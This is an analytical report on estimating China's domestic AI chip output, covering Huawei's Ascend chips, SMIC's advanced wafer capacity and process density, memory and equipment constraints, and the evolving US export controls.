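# China's growing chip production and what it means for AI compute outside US control

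## What has to be estimated, and how an AI chip is made

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a packaged processor for training or running AI models. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) cites a figure of about 25,000 for the number OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and clusters have grown a great deal since. The American company Nvidia designs the largest share of the world's supply. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's processors, and SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the fast memory that sits beside them. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Since October 2022, the US government has used its influence over this supply chain to limit both the AI chips China can buy and the tools it can use to make its own.

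China is building its own supply chain for AI chips, parallel to the one the US controls. Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, SMIC, a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures the processors, and the memory maker CXMT is learning to produce the fast memory they need. The number to estimate is how many AI chips China can make this way without US permission. A higher number means more computing power for Chinese AI developers, and possibly for buyers in other countries whose supply the US government would prefer to control.

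Most of the available figures are outside estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based this on the total memory Huawei could plausibly obtain, and the result agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of how many chips Huawei expects to ship.

### Three meanings of "non-US compute"

"Non-US compute" can mean chips located outside the United States, chips designed by a non-American company, or chips that the US government cannot stop from being made and sold. These definitions give very different totals, and only the third is relevant to whether US permission is needed. Three cases show how much the definitions differ.

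| Chip | Sits outside the US | Non-US designer | Washington cannot stop its manufacture and sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip in a Malaysian data centre | Yes | No | No |
| European design, made by TSMC in Taiwan | Usually | Yes | No |
| Huawei chip, made by SMIC in China | Yes | Yes | Mostly true, apart from foreign inputs |

The Malaysian chip is outside the United States but still subject to US export controls. Since 19 November 2026 an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.) A licence is also required if, after delivery, the operator turns a large block of its computing over to Chinese-headquartered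 customers. The US government cannot enter the data centre and switch the machines off, but it can refuse the next shipment, which is a serious threat to an operator that has to keep renewing its hardware.

The European-designed chip can be sold without involving an American company, but it still falls under US jurisdiction through the foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, BIS claims authority over goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, and TSMC's factories use a lot of American equipment. The November 2026 rule keeps the worldwide scope of that claim for advanced chips. It also narrows a foundry's options when a designer outside BIS's approved categories orders an advanced processor. The foundry must presume that the part is a controlled data-centre chip, and how it can rebut that presumption depends on where the designer and its parent company are based. The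 US may well impose no requirements on a sale between two European firms today, but it has the power to, so the chip does not count as non-US supply.

The Huawei chip comes closest to being outside US control. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that in May 2025 BIS judged that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in breach of US controls, and warned that using them would be a violation. Such a warning can deter companies outside China that do business with Americans, but it has little effect on a Chinese company buying from Huawei in China.

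Washington's leverage over Ascend comes mainly from the chips' foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, about 430,000 use memory from an old Samsung stockpile or from smuggling in 2025, and another 80,000 use other smuggled memory. So about a third of the year's output depends on foreign memory that Huawei bought before the United States restricted it or obtained despite the restriction. Those chips will run for years, but they are poor evidence of what China can make once the stockpile is gone. Even an Ascend with only Chinese parts is made in a factory full of imported machines, so it is only partly independent of US permission.

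### From design file to server

The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, is a convenient example of how an AI chip is made. Huawei's engineers first describe the circuit's logic, then use electronic design automation software to turn that description into a physical blueprint. They have to fit the blueprint to one manufacturing process, using technical data from the factory, and Grunewald and Phenicie put the design time for a leading AI chip at a year or more. A company in Huawei's position therefore cannot simply take a finished design to another foundry. The US can also put pressure on China by restricting sales of design software. BIS told the software's makers in May 2025 that they needed licences for sales to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms.

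SMIC then starts processing the wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, 300 mm across for advanced chips. Machines deposit a layer of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etch away the material that the developed pattern leaves exposed. Other machines implant impurities to change how the silicon conducts, and polish the surface flat. The sequence repeats layer by layer through hundreds of steps, first to build the transistors and then the metal wiring above them.

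China's disadvantage is greatest in lithography, the projection step. It can still buy some deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but it cannot buy any of the newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print finer lines. SMIC gets around the lack of EUV by exposing a single layer several times with DUV, a technique called multipatterning, which slows the factory down and raises its costs. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

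Analysts measure a factory's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of discs it begins processing. China's national total is nearly useless for estimating AI chip production, because AI chips depend on advanced capacity, meaning logic processes of the 7 nanometre (nm) class and below. In the third quarter of 2023, according to data in the Federal Reserve's *Developments in Chinese Chipmaking*, plants in China had 30% of the world's capacity for processes of 28 nm and above, and none of its capacity at 5 nm and below. The nanometre label stopped matching any physical dimension long ago and is best read as the name of a generation, like 4G or 5G in telephones.

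A smaller number still means more transistors in the same area. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. TSMC reached the 7 nm class in 2018. SMIC reached it in 2022 according to the Federal Reserve data, while Grunewald and Phenicie date its volume production to 2023, so SMIC was four or five years behind at that generation.

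After the last layer is finished, a saw cuts the wafer into individual pieces of silicon called dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic. A speck of dust or a misaligned layer can ruin a die, and the share of dies that work is called the yield. Yields can differ widely between manufacturers. When 3 nm production began in 2022, reported yields were 10–20% at Samsung and 60–80% at TSMC. Two factories that start the same number of wafers can therefore produce very different numbers of usable dies.

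A bigger die is also more likely to contain a defect. The 910C had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI says Huawei shrank the design once it had to depend on SMIC, after relying on TSMC for many of the large dies, and this explanation seems right.

The next part is memory, which must supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies with vertical connections running through the silicon. It is placed next to the logic die so that thousands of short wires can join the two. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the leading producers. In China, CXMT is the main producer, and a smaller firm, XMC, is starting production. Because Chinese HBM was scarce at the start of 2026, Huawei split the Ascend 950 into two versions with the same logic. The 950DT has HBM and moves 4 terabytes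 of data a second. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second and probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. Huawei intends the 950PR for the stage of running a model that processes the user's prompt, where arithmetic matters more than memory speed.

Packaging joins the parts into a finished AI chip. In a chip with HBM, the logic dies and memory stacks usually sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense wiring that carries data between them, and the whole assembly goes into one protective package. TSMC does this for Nvidia with a method called CoWoS. China has long been strong in ordinary packaging, with 22% of the world's assembly, test and packaging plants in a 2021 industry count, but Taiwanese companies dominated advanced packaging. A failed package wastes the good logic dies and memory inside it. Each Ascend 950 contains two logic dies,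 so a count of dies will be twice the count of chips, and readers of production estimates need to check which one an estimate uses.

Customers mostly buy servers, which typically hold four to eight AI chips with an ordinary processor and networking equipment. Huawei also links servers into much larger systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system joins 72 in one rack. Production estimates count packaged chips, not the servers or systems built from them.

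### US controls since 2019

The United States began by restricting particular companies and later moved to whole categories of chip, machine and memory.

- 2019–2020: BIS put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which obliged suppliers of controlled US goods to obtain a licence, and added SMIC in December 2020. In May 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that any factory in the world makes for Huawei with US technology.
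- October 2022: BIS restricted sales to China of AI chips above a performance threshold, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. It also restricted Chinese AI chip designers' access to foreign factories, and exports of chipmaking equipment and design software. Japan and the Netherlands announced equipment controls of their own in May and June 2023.
- October 2023: BIS caught the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had trimmed to fit under the threshold. From 17 November it also required licences for Chinese-headquartered buyers located elsewhere, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) recounts.
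- December 2024: The controls reached HBM on a country-wide basis, a change that heads the list in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. BIS also added 140 entities to its list.
- 2025: The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January, and the Trump administration dropped it in May. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, came under a licence requirement in the spring and won approval in August on condition that the US government received 15% of the proceeds. In September BIS extended its listings to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the change in November; BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.
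- January 2026: BIS began to consider sales to China of the stronger H200 case by case, alongside a 25% tariff that the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) analyses. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its US shipments, the law firm Pillsbury notes. Nvidia had still sold none by 24 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).
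- May 2026: BIS confirmed that Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China still needed licences. The end of the Diffusion Rule had left this in doubt for a year, and companies may have shipped Nvidia's most advanced chips through the gap, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reported.
- November 2026: BIS imposed licences on advanced chips for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It did the same for chips bound for any data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more computing than roughly 760 H100s would supply.

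### The estimating chain

An estimate of output follows the same path as the chip. Every finished chip needs logic dies, memory and a place on a packaging line, so whichever runs out first sets the total:

$$N = y \cdot \min\left(\frac{L}{a},\ \frac{M}{b},\ S\right)$$

$N$ is the number of working chips produced in a year. $L$ is the supply of working logic dies, and $a$ is the number each chip needs. $M$ and $b$ are the corresponding numbers for memory stacks. $S$ is the number of packages the lines can start, and $y$ is the share of packages that work. Suppose a company has enough logic dies for 2 million chips, memory for 1 million and packaging capacity for 1.5 million, and that 90% of packages work. Memory limits it to 1 million packages, so it ships 900,000 chips. Building another logic factory would not increase output unless the company also got more memory.

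The binding constraint on chip production is the input that runs out first. Epoch AI considers this to be HBM for Huawei in 2026, because Chinese producers supply enough for only about 240,000 of the year's chips. New capacity at SMIC may therefore not lead to more AI chips.

Huawei avoided part of its memory shortage by designing the 950PR around a different kind of memory, and that version accounts for half of the 2026 estimate, 750,000 chips. An estimator therefore has to run the calculation separately for each chip type and add up the results, without counting the same logic dies twice. The memory supply also has to include stockpiled and smuggled memory as well as domestic production. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, so chip output in 2025 was well above what domestic memory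 production could support. Capacity figures can also mislead because they often describe the end of a year, when a factory is at its largest. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it, so capacity that opens in December adds no chips to that year's count.

The last step turns chips into computing power:

$$C = \sum_i N_i \times p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the performance of one chip of type $i$, usually as a multiple of Nvidia's H100. Adjusting for performance changes the estimate more than any other step. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei makes 1.5 million chips, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million, but that their computing power equals 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The average Huawei Ascend chip has about 0.6 times the performance of an H100, while the average Nvidia chip has nearly 4 times.

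Both figures measure a flow, the compute a company adds in one year. The stock is all the compute installed and still running, so it can grow even in a year when production falls. China's stock includes Ascends from earlier years and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought or smuggled.

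## Estimating China's capacity for advanced wafers

The supply of logic dies depends first on wafers, and headlines about Chinese wafer output are a poor guide to that supply. China exported $341 billion of integrated circuits in the first ten months of 2026, 111% more than a year earlier, Ma reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). Ma's article, in the state-owned Global Times, treats the jump as a sign of rapid technological advance, but the figure covers chips of every kind and is in dollars, so it rises with prices as well as output. Memory prices were already surging in late 2025, according to SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun in *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits*.

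Revenue rankings are also a poor measure of advanced capacity. SMIC took 5.4% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, just behind Samsung's 5.9%, according to data from the research firm TrendForce reported in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). But Samsung began 3 nm production in 2022, and SMIC still sells no chips close to that level.

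### Mature and advanced capacity

Most of the capacity that Chinese foundries are adding is for mature processes, which cannot make a competitive AI processor. Hua Hong, another large Chinese foundry, had record revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and its president credited demand from AI, according to *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (Global Times, 2026). *China specialty foundry Hua Hong Grace rides 40nm low-power process* (Li, 2026) reports that the company's 40 nm process has recently become stable in mass production, but that process is several generations behind the 7 nm class. AI servers also contain many simple chips, for example to regulate power, so AI demand can fill a mature factory without increasing the supply of AI processors.

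SMIC has both advanced and mature lines. In the third quarter of 2026 it could process 1.117 million wafers a month, measured in 8-inch (200 mm) equivalents. AI chips use 12-inch (300 mm) wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so SMIC's total equals about 496,000 of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. By these figures, advanced lines make up roughly 9–12% of SMIC's capacity, and mature lines can process about 440,000 wafers a month. The split is approximate because SMIC counts in "standard logic" equivalents and may weight wafers by something besides area.

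SMIC's capacity rose by the equivalent of about 43,000 12-inch wafers a month in the year to September 2026, while SemiAnalysis expected advanced capacity to grow by 15,000 during 2026. If that forecast was right, about a third of SMIC's expansion was advanced. The share for China as a whole is probably lower, because its other foundries are mostly adding mature capacity.

All of this capacity is small next to TSMC's. TSMC's 2 nm process, just one of its several advanced processes, is on course to reach a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026).

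### What SMIC's accounts show

SMIC does not report capacity, output or revenue for its advanced processes. Its quarterly results are still the firmest evidence available about the company, and those for July to September 2026 were strong. The table combines figures from the company's unaudited results, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026), with capacity and utilisation from a year earlier.

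| SMIC | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.38 billion | $3.19 billion | +34% |
| Gross margin | 22.0% | 29.9% | +7.9 points |
| Wafers sold (8-inch equivalents) | 2.50 million | 3.03 million | +21% |
| Monthly capacity (8-inch equivalents) | 1.02 million | 1.117 million | about +9% |
| Utilisation | 95.8% | 97.3% | +1.5 points |
| Smartphone share of wafer revenue | 21.5% | 14.3% | −7.2 points |
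| Industrial and automotive share | 11.9% | 19.3% | +7.4 points |

Revenue grew almost four times as fast as capacity. Part of the difference is price: 凤凰网 calculates that SMIC earned about $1,008 per 8-inch equivalent, some 11% more than a year before. It is tempting to read a higher average price as a sign of more advanced wafers, which sell for more. The trouble is that the average depends on two unknowns. If advanced wafers are a fraction $f$ of volume and sell for $k$ times the mature price $p_m$, the average price is

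$$\bar{p} = p_m\,[1 + f(k-1)]$$

If advanced wafers make up 12% of volume and sell for four times the mature price, the average wafer price is 36% above the mature price. The average is the same if they make up 6% of volume and sell for seven times the mature price. An analyst who knows only the average cannot tell which case is true, though the first implies twice as much advanced capacity as the second.

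SMIC was also raising prices, and in August it told customers to expect "fairer pricing" (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). SMIC forecasts fourth-quarter revenue growth of 4–6%, and its management expects about half of that to come from price and product mix and half from shipments (付 and 王, Everbright Securities, 2026, *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*).

Management's explanation for SMIC's strong quarter suggests that the demand came from chips other than AI processors. Zhao said that demand for "AI-related" chips had exceeded SMIC's expectations, and the examples Ma lists are BCD chips, specialty memory and controllers. BCD is a family of processes for making power-management chips, which have to handle higher voltages than processors and gain little from tiny transistors. 付 and 王 add that weak demand for phone and consumer chips freed capacity, which SMIC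 moved to BCD and specialty memory. A factory can switch a line from phone chips to power chips that easily only if both use mature processes, so this shift probably happened almost entirely outside the advanced lines.

SMIC's revenue breakdown by customer industry does not help much either. Smartphone revenue fell 10.3% over the year while revenue from computers and tablets rose 62.4%, according to 中财网's *中芯国际Q3超预期 AI配套芯片拉动成熟制程供不应求* (2026). SMIC could have moved advanced wafers from Huawei's Kirin phone processors to its Ascend AI chips, but the figures would fit equally well with cheap phones selling badly and laptop makers buying more controllers. SMIC has no separate category for AI chips, and Ascend dies could be counted in any of several.

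Even the volume figures are too imprecise to isolate the advanced lines. SMIC's capacity multiplied by its utilisation implies output of roughly 3.23 million 8-inch equivalents in the quarter, about 200,000 more than it sold. Inventory, research wafers or a difference in definitions could explain the gap. But 60,000 advanced 12-inch wafers a month would equal about 405,000 8-inch equivalents a quarter, so the gap is about half the size of the advanced output an analyst would be trying to detect.

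SMIC's accounts are more useful for setting limits on its advanced capacity. Its 12-inch wafers brought in 78.9% of wafer revenue, which is a very loose upper limit on the share from advanced processes because many mature chips are also made on 12-inch wafers. With 97.3% of its capacity in use, SMIC can make many more advanced wafers only by installing equipment or converting lines that already have customers. Depreciation and amortisation came to $946 million, about 42% of the cost of sales, so the company is still writing off the cost of a great deal of recent construction. These figures don't show how much of the new equipment is for 7 nm.

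### Equipment, buildings and finished chips

Analysts therefore look outside the accounts. One way is to track equipment deliveries through customs data and the revenue that equipment makers report from China. An analyst who knows how many lithography, etching and deposition tools a 7 nm line needs for each thousand wafers a month can then calculate an upper limit on capacity. This method first revealed the scale of Huawei's own factory-building. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on wafer-making equipment in 2024, up 27% in a year. Huawei had bought effectively none in 2022, but by 2024 it was the world's fourth-largest customer.

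However, tool deliveries are a poor guide to when production will start. Chinese firms often know roughly when a US control is coming, and Japan and the Netherlands have tended to match US rules six months late or not at all. Chinese buyers use the gap to order years' worth of tools, so a surge in imports may reflect the date of a rule more than the date a factory will open. Huawei also takes some machines apart to copy them, and those never make wafers for sale.

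ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV scanner, can print 7 nm-class logic, but foundries also use it for mature chips. As of September 2025, ASML could still sell it to China, including to some SMIC sites. A factory may declare one purpose for a tool and use it for another, and Patel and colleagues think Chinese firms may have diverted more than $30 billion of imported equipment. Estimates of advanced capacity will therefore be too high if they count every such scanner and too low if they rely on declared purposes.

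Satellite images and planning records give earlier warning, because they can show a new factory years before it sells anything. The size of the factory's cleanroom, the dust-free hall that houses the machines, limits how many machines it can hold. But a cleanroom can stay half empty for a long time, and a factory looks much the same from outside whether it is equipped for 7 nm or 28 nm chips. It is also hard to establish who owns a factory linked to Huawei, because the company works through a growing network of affiliated firms.

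Finished chips are the best evidence about the manufacturing process, but they are nearly useless for estimating volume because they don't show how many wafers a manufacturer starts or how many dies it discards. In a teardown, engineers buy a product, remove the chip, cut through it and measure its smallest structures under an electron microscope. Before a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, observers had guessed that SMIC made it on a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or a revised version of its existing one, and SMIC had published no roadmap that settled the question. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified the new N+3 process and found it much less dense than commercial 5 nm processes.

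Teardowns can also lead engineers to conclude too much about other products. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) argued that N+3 was not viable for data-centre AI chips, because they are much larger than phone processors and yields would be low. The concern about yield is reasonable, but Huawei appears to have been making such chips on N+3 already. According to Epoch AI's analysis, the Ascend 950's compute dies are made on N+3, and the 950PR version was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. The 950 dies are about 400 square millimetres each, against about 140 for the Kirin. If Epoch AI is right about the process, low yields may make AI chips on N+3 expensive, but they do not prevent Huawei from producing them.

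### How many advanced wafers

Analysts combine these clues with interviews and supply-chain data to model capacity. Patel and colleagues published the clearest public series of estimates, which they call conservative. In September 2025, they estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. These estimates rise by exactly a third each year, so the later figures may be based more on an assumed growth rate than on a count of individual production lines.

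The wording also leaves open whether 60,000 is the figure for the end of 2026 or the average for the year. The first reading, with steady growth, gives about 630,000 wafer starts over the year, and the second gives 720,000. The second total is about 14% higher, so choosing the wrong reading would skew an estimate of chip output even if the assumed yield were correct.

The series is now more than a year old. The 2026 evidence adds a good deal about demand for SMIC's advanced wafers but does not include a new count. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. Epoch AI's production estimate works backwards from memory chips, so it does not provide a wafer figure.

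Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend by the end of 2025. This is compatible with Liang and Li's account if Huawei gets enough wafers to match its scarce memory while smaller designers go short. Liang and Li also compare the supply of wafers with design skill, whereas Patel and colleagues compare it with memory. A shortage of wafers across 15 companies is weak evidence about the total supply, since demand could have outgrown 60,000 wafers a month as easily as 45,000.

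About 60,000 wafers a month is therefore still the best working estimate for SMIC at the end of 2026, though nobody outside the company can check this forecast directly. China's total could be higher because the series leaves out two other possible sources of capacity.

The first is Huawei, which helped create SiCarrier, a toolmaker that has raised $2.8 billion. Patel and colleagues believe this money is paying for factories that Huawei's own employees will run. They also cite reporting that these factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. That forecast looks far too optimistic so far. In August 2026, James still called SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry, Huawei's flagship phone processor uses an SMIC process, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the dies for the Ascend 950. Some Huawei-linked lines may be running mature processes or trials, and a few could be making advanced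 chips that no one has yet taken apart. The spending shows that Huawei has the means to add capacity, but there is no good basis yet for estimating how many wafers it could add.

The other source is the Hua Hong group, whose affiliate HLMC may become a second advanced foundry. The Chinese government is making SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 processes to HLMC and Hua Hong, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). (STEEL is SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory.) A licence could save HLMC years of development, but HLMC still needs the machines and has to learn to run the process on them, so the deal should not add to estimates of 2026 capacity. It matters more for later years, and for US policy, because sanctions on SMIC alone become less effective once other companies can run the same process.

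### SMIC's processes, from N+2 to N+4

A wafer count doesn't measure how much circuitry each wafer holds. By 2022, SMIC was shipping chips made on its first 7 nm-class process, N+1. Its successor, N+2, appeared in Huawei's Kirin 9000s phone processor in late 2023 and in two later Kirin models. N+3, which SemiAnalysis regards as a third-generation 7 nm process, first appeared in the Kirin 9030.

The STEEL Team and colleagues took apart the Kirin 9030, made on SMIC's N+3 process, and compared it with the MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip made on TSMC's N6. N6 is a refinement of TSMC's 7 nm process that uses some EUV. The team measured density as a weighted average over two standard circuits, a simple logic gate (60%) and a storage element (40%), so that processes can be compared even when the chips are very different. The density was 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for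 N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. SMIC has therefore matched N6's density without EUV.

| SMIC process | Chips | Density (million transistors per mm²) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | Kirin 9000s, 9010, 9020 | about 93 | Calculated from cell dimensions |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030; Ascend 950 and 960 | 113.4 | Teardown measurement |
| N+4 | Probably Ascend 970 | 137.8 | Projection |
| N+5 | Not known | 163.6 | Projection |

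The N+2 figure follows from the size of a standard cell, the small block of transistors that designers repeat across a chip. From N+2 to N+3, SMIC cut both the cell's height (from 252 to 228 nm) and the spacing between transistor gates by 9.5%. Each cell therefore takes up about 82% of its former area, which makes N+3 about 22% denser. Huawei used the gain to fit more into a chip almost the same size as the previous Kirin, including an extra processor core and six graphics units instead of four.

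Reaching this density was much harder for SMIC than for TSMC. The finest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nm apart, closer than the 36 nm in Intel's current Panther Lake processors, and a DUV machine cannot print lines that close together directly. The measurements fit a method called self-aligned quadruple patterning. The factory prints widely spaced lines, coats the sides of each with another material and removes the originals, which leaves two thinner lines in place of each one. It then repeats the process on those to get four. TSMC's N6 spaces its finest wires about 40 nm apart and needs only one round of doubling.

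These extra steps affect the capacity estimate as well as the cost, because they take up machine time. A factory that moves from N+2 to N+3 with the same equipment will probably start fewer wafers a month, so 60,000 wafers a month on N+3 require more equipment than 60,000 on N+2. A forecast that applies a density gain to an unchanged wafer count may count part of the improvement twice.

SMIC's chips are also inefficient, despite their high density. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. This gap overstates SMIC's weakness because some of it comes from Huawei's core design, but the STEEL Team and colleagues also blame the older process. Efficiency matters nearly as much as transistor count for AI chips, because data-centre operators have to supply and cool every watt.

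The comparison with N6 also overstates SMIC's position because Nvidia no longer uses a process that old. Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's N3P, which is about twice as dense as N+3. Huawei's own density figures can make this gap look smaller than it is. Its roadmap gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 phone processor, about 37% more than the teardown found, so Huawei must be counting differently. From 2026, Huawei also counts transistors across stacked layers of silicon but divides by the area of a single layer, which makes its later figures even harder to compare with a foundry's.

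The STEEL Team and colleagues projected N+4 from what SMIC could still shrink. They assume a cell height of 198 nm and a gate spacing of 54 nm, which would give 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about level with TSMC's N5. Epoch AI also expects a density gain of about 20%. SMIC would probably need quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer, and the teardown team expects the move to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the move to N+3. N+5 would need a bigger change, moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer.

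Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2027 AI chip, the Ascend 960, to stay on N+3 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first to use N+4. Until then, Huawei can add transistors to its AI chips only by using more silicon in each one, which uses up SMIC's wafers faster. TSMC aims to have its 1.6 nm-class process in production by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029, so its chips should stay about twice as dense as SMIC's even if SMIC keeps to schedule.

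## Judging how fast the factories can grow

SMIC can add advanced wafers only as fast as it can get machines, and it needs many kinds. Every wafer has to pass through all of them, usually many times, so the kind in shortest supply limits the whole production line. A line's capacity is roughly

$$W = \min_j \frac{n_j\, r_j\, h_j}{v_j}$$

where $W$ is wafers per month, $n_j$ is the number of machines of kind $j$, $r_j$ is how many wafers one machine handles in an hour, $h_j$ is its productive hours in a month, and $v_j$ is the number of passes each wafer needs. Export controls hold down $n_j$. Multipatterning, SMIC's substitute for EUV, raises $v_j$.

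### Where the machines come from

A factory needs lithography machines (scanners), etching machines, deposition machines, and inspection machines that find defects and measure whether the layers line up. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the six largest equipment suppliers as ASML, three American companies (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and two Japanese ones (Tokyo Electron and Advantest). The domestic shares below are 2025 figures from China's semiconductor industry association, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

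| Kind of machine | Main foreign suppliers | Leading Chinese makers | Domestic share of Chinese purchases | Limits on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, Nikon | SMEE, Aishengna | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging | Ban on EUV; controls on many DUV models |
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | AMEC, Naura | Over 40% | Controls on advanced machines |
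| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura | Over 40% | Controls on advanced machines |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA | SiCarrier, a recent entrant | 25% | Controls on advanced machines |

Across all kinds of equipment, the association put the domestic share at 35% in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. CSIS estimated 9.6% for 2023, while the research firm Bernstein put the share at 15%.

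The 35% figure looks high. Goldman Sachs forecasts that Chinese factories will spend $44.3 billion on equipment in 2026, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). If they spent about that much in 2025, a 35% share would mean roughly $15 billion in sales for Chinese toolmakers. Naura, the largest of them, had only about $4 billion in revenue in the first three quarters, and some of that came from its battery and solar businesses. The association may be counting orders or machines instead of money. The domestic share also rises whenever factories pause foreign purchases after stockpiling, even if Chinese toolmakers sell no more.

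Even so, Chinese toolmakers are growing quickly. Naura's revenue for those three quarters was 27.1 billion yuan, compared with 6.05 billion in all of 2020. AMEC, which specialises in etching, grew by more than 30% in 2025. SiCarrier, which is linked to Huawei, showed about 30 machines at a trade fair in March 2025 and reportedly had orders worth more than 10 billion yuan by September.

The memory maker YMTC shows how far a Chinese chipmaker can go in replacing foreign machines with Chinese ones. It bought roughly half its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 US export controls, and TrendForce reports that it is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese machines. But YMTC makes flash memory, which gains capacity by stacking layers and so depends heavily on etching and deposition. Advanced logic factories depend much more on lithography, where Chinese suppliers are weakest.

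Since the end of 2025, the Chinese government has required factories to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. A factory could meet that requirement with Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning machines and still buy every critical lithography scanner from ASML. The domestic share of equipment can therefore rise for years while the supply of scanners still limits how fast the factories can grow.

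### How DUV machines print 7 nm and 5 nm chips

The finest spacing a scanner can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light, $\lambda$, and on its numerical aperture, $NA$, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect:

$$p_{\min} = 2k_1\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

The factor $k_1$ reflects the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25 for a regular pattern of lines. An immersion DUV machine, which puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer, uses 193 nm light and has a numerical aperture of 1.35. The smallest spacing it can theoretically print is therefore about 71 nm from one line to the next, and in practice factories achieve a little under 80 nm. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5 nm light and has an aperture of 0.33, so its theoretical limit is about 20 nm.

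One round of line doubling reduces the finest line spacing a DUV machine can achieve from just under 80 nm to just under 40 nm. N+3 has a wire spacing of 32.5 nm, so SMIC needs quadruple patterning. This method produces only long parallel lines, which the factory has to cut with further exposures wherever the circuit needs a gap. For less regular patterns, a factory can instead split the design across several masks and print and etch them in turn. Each mask has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres.

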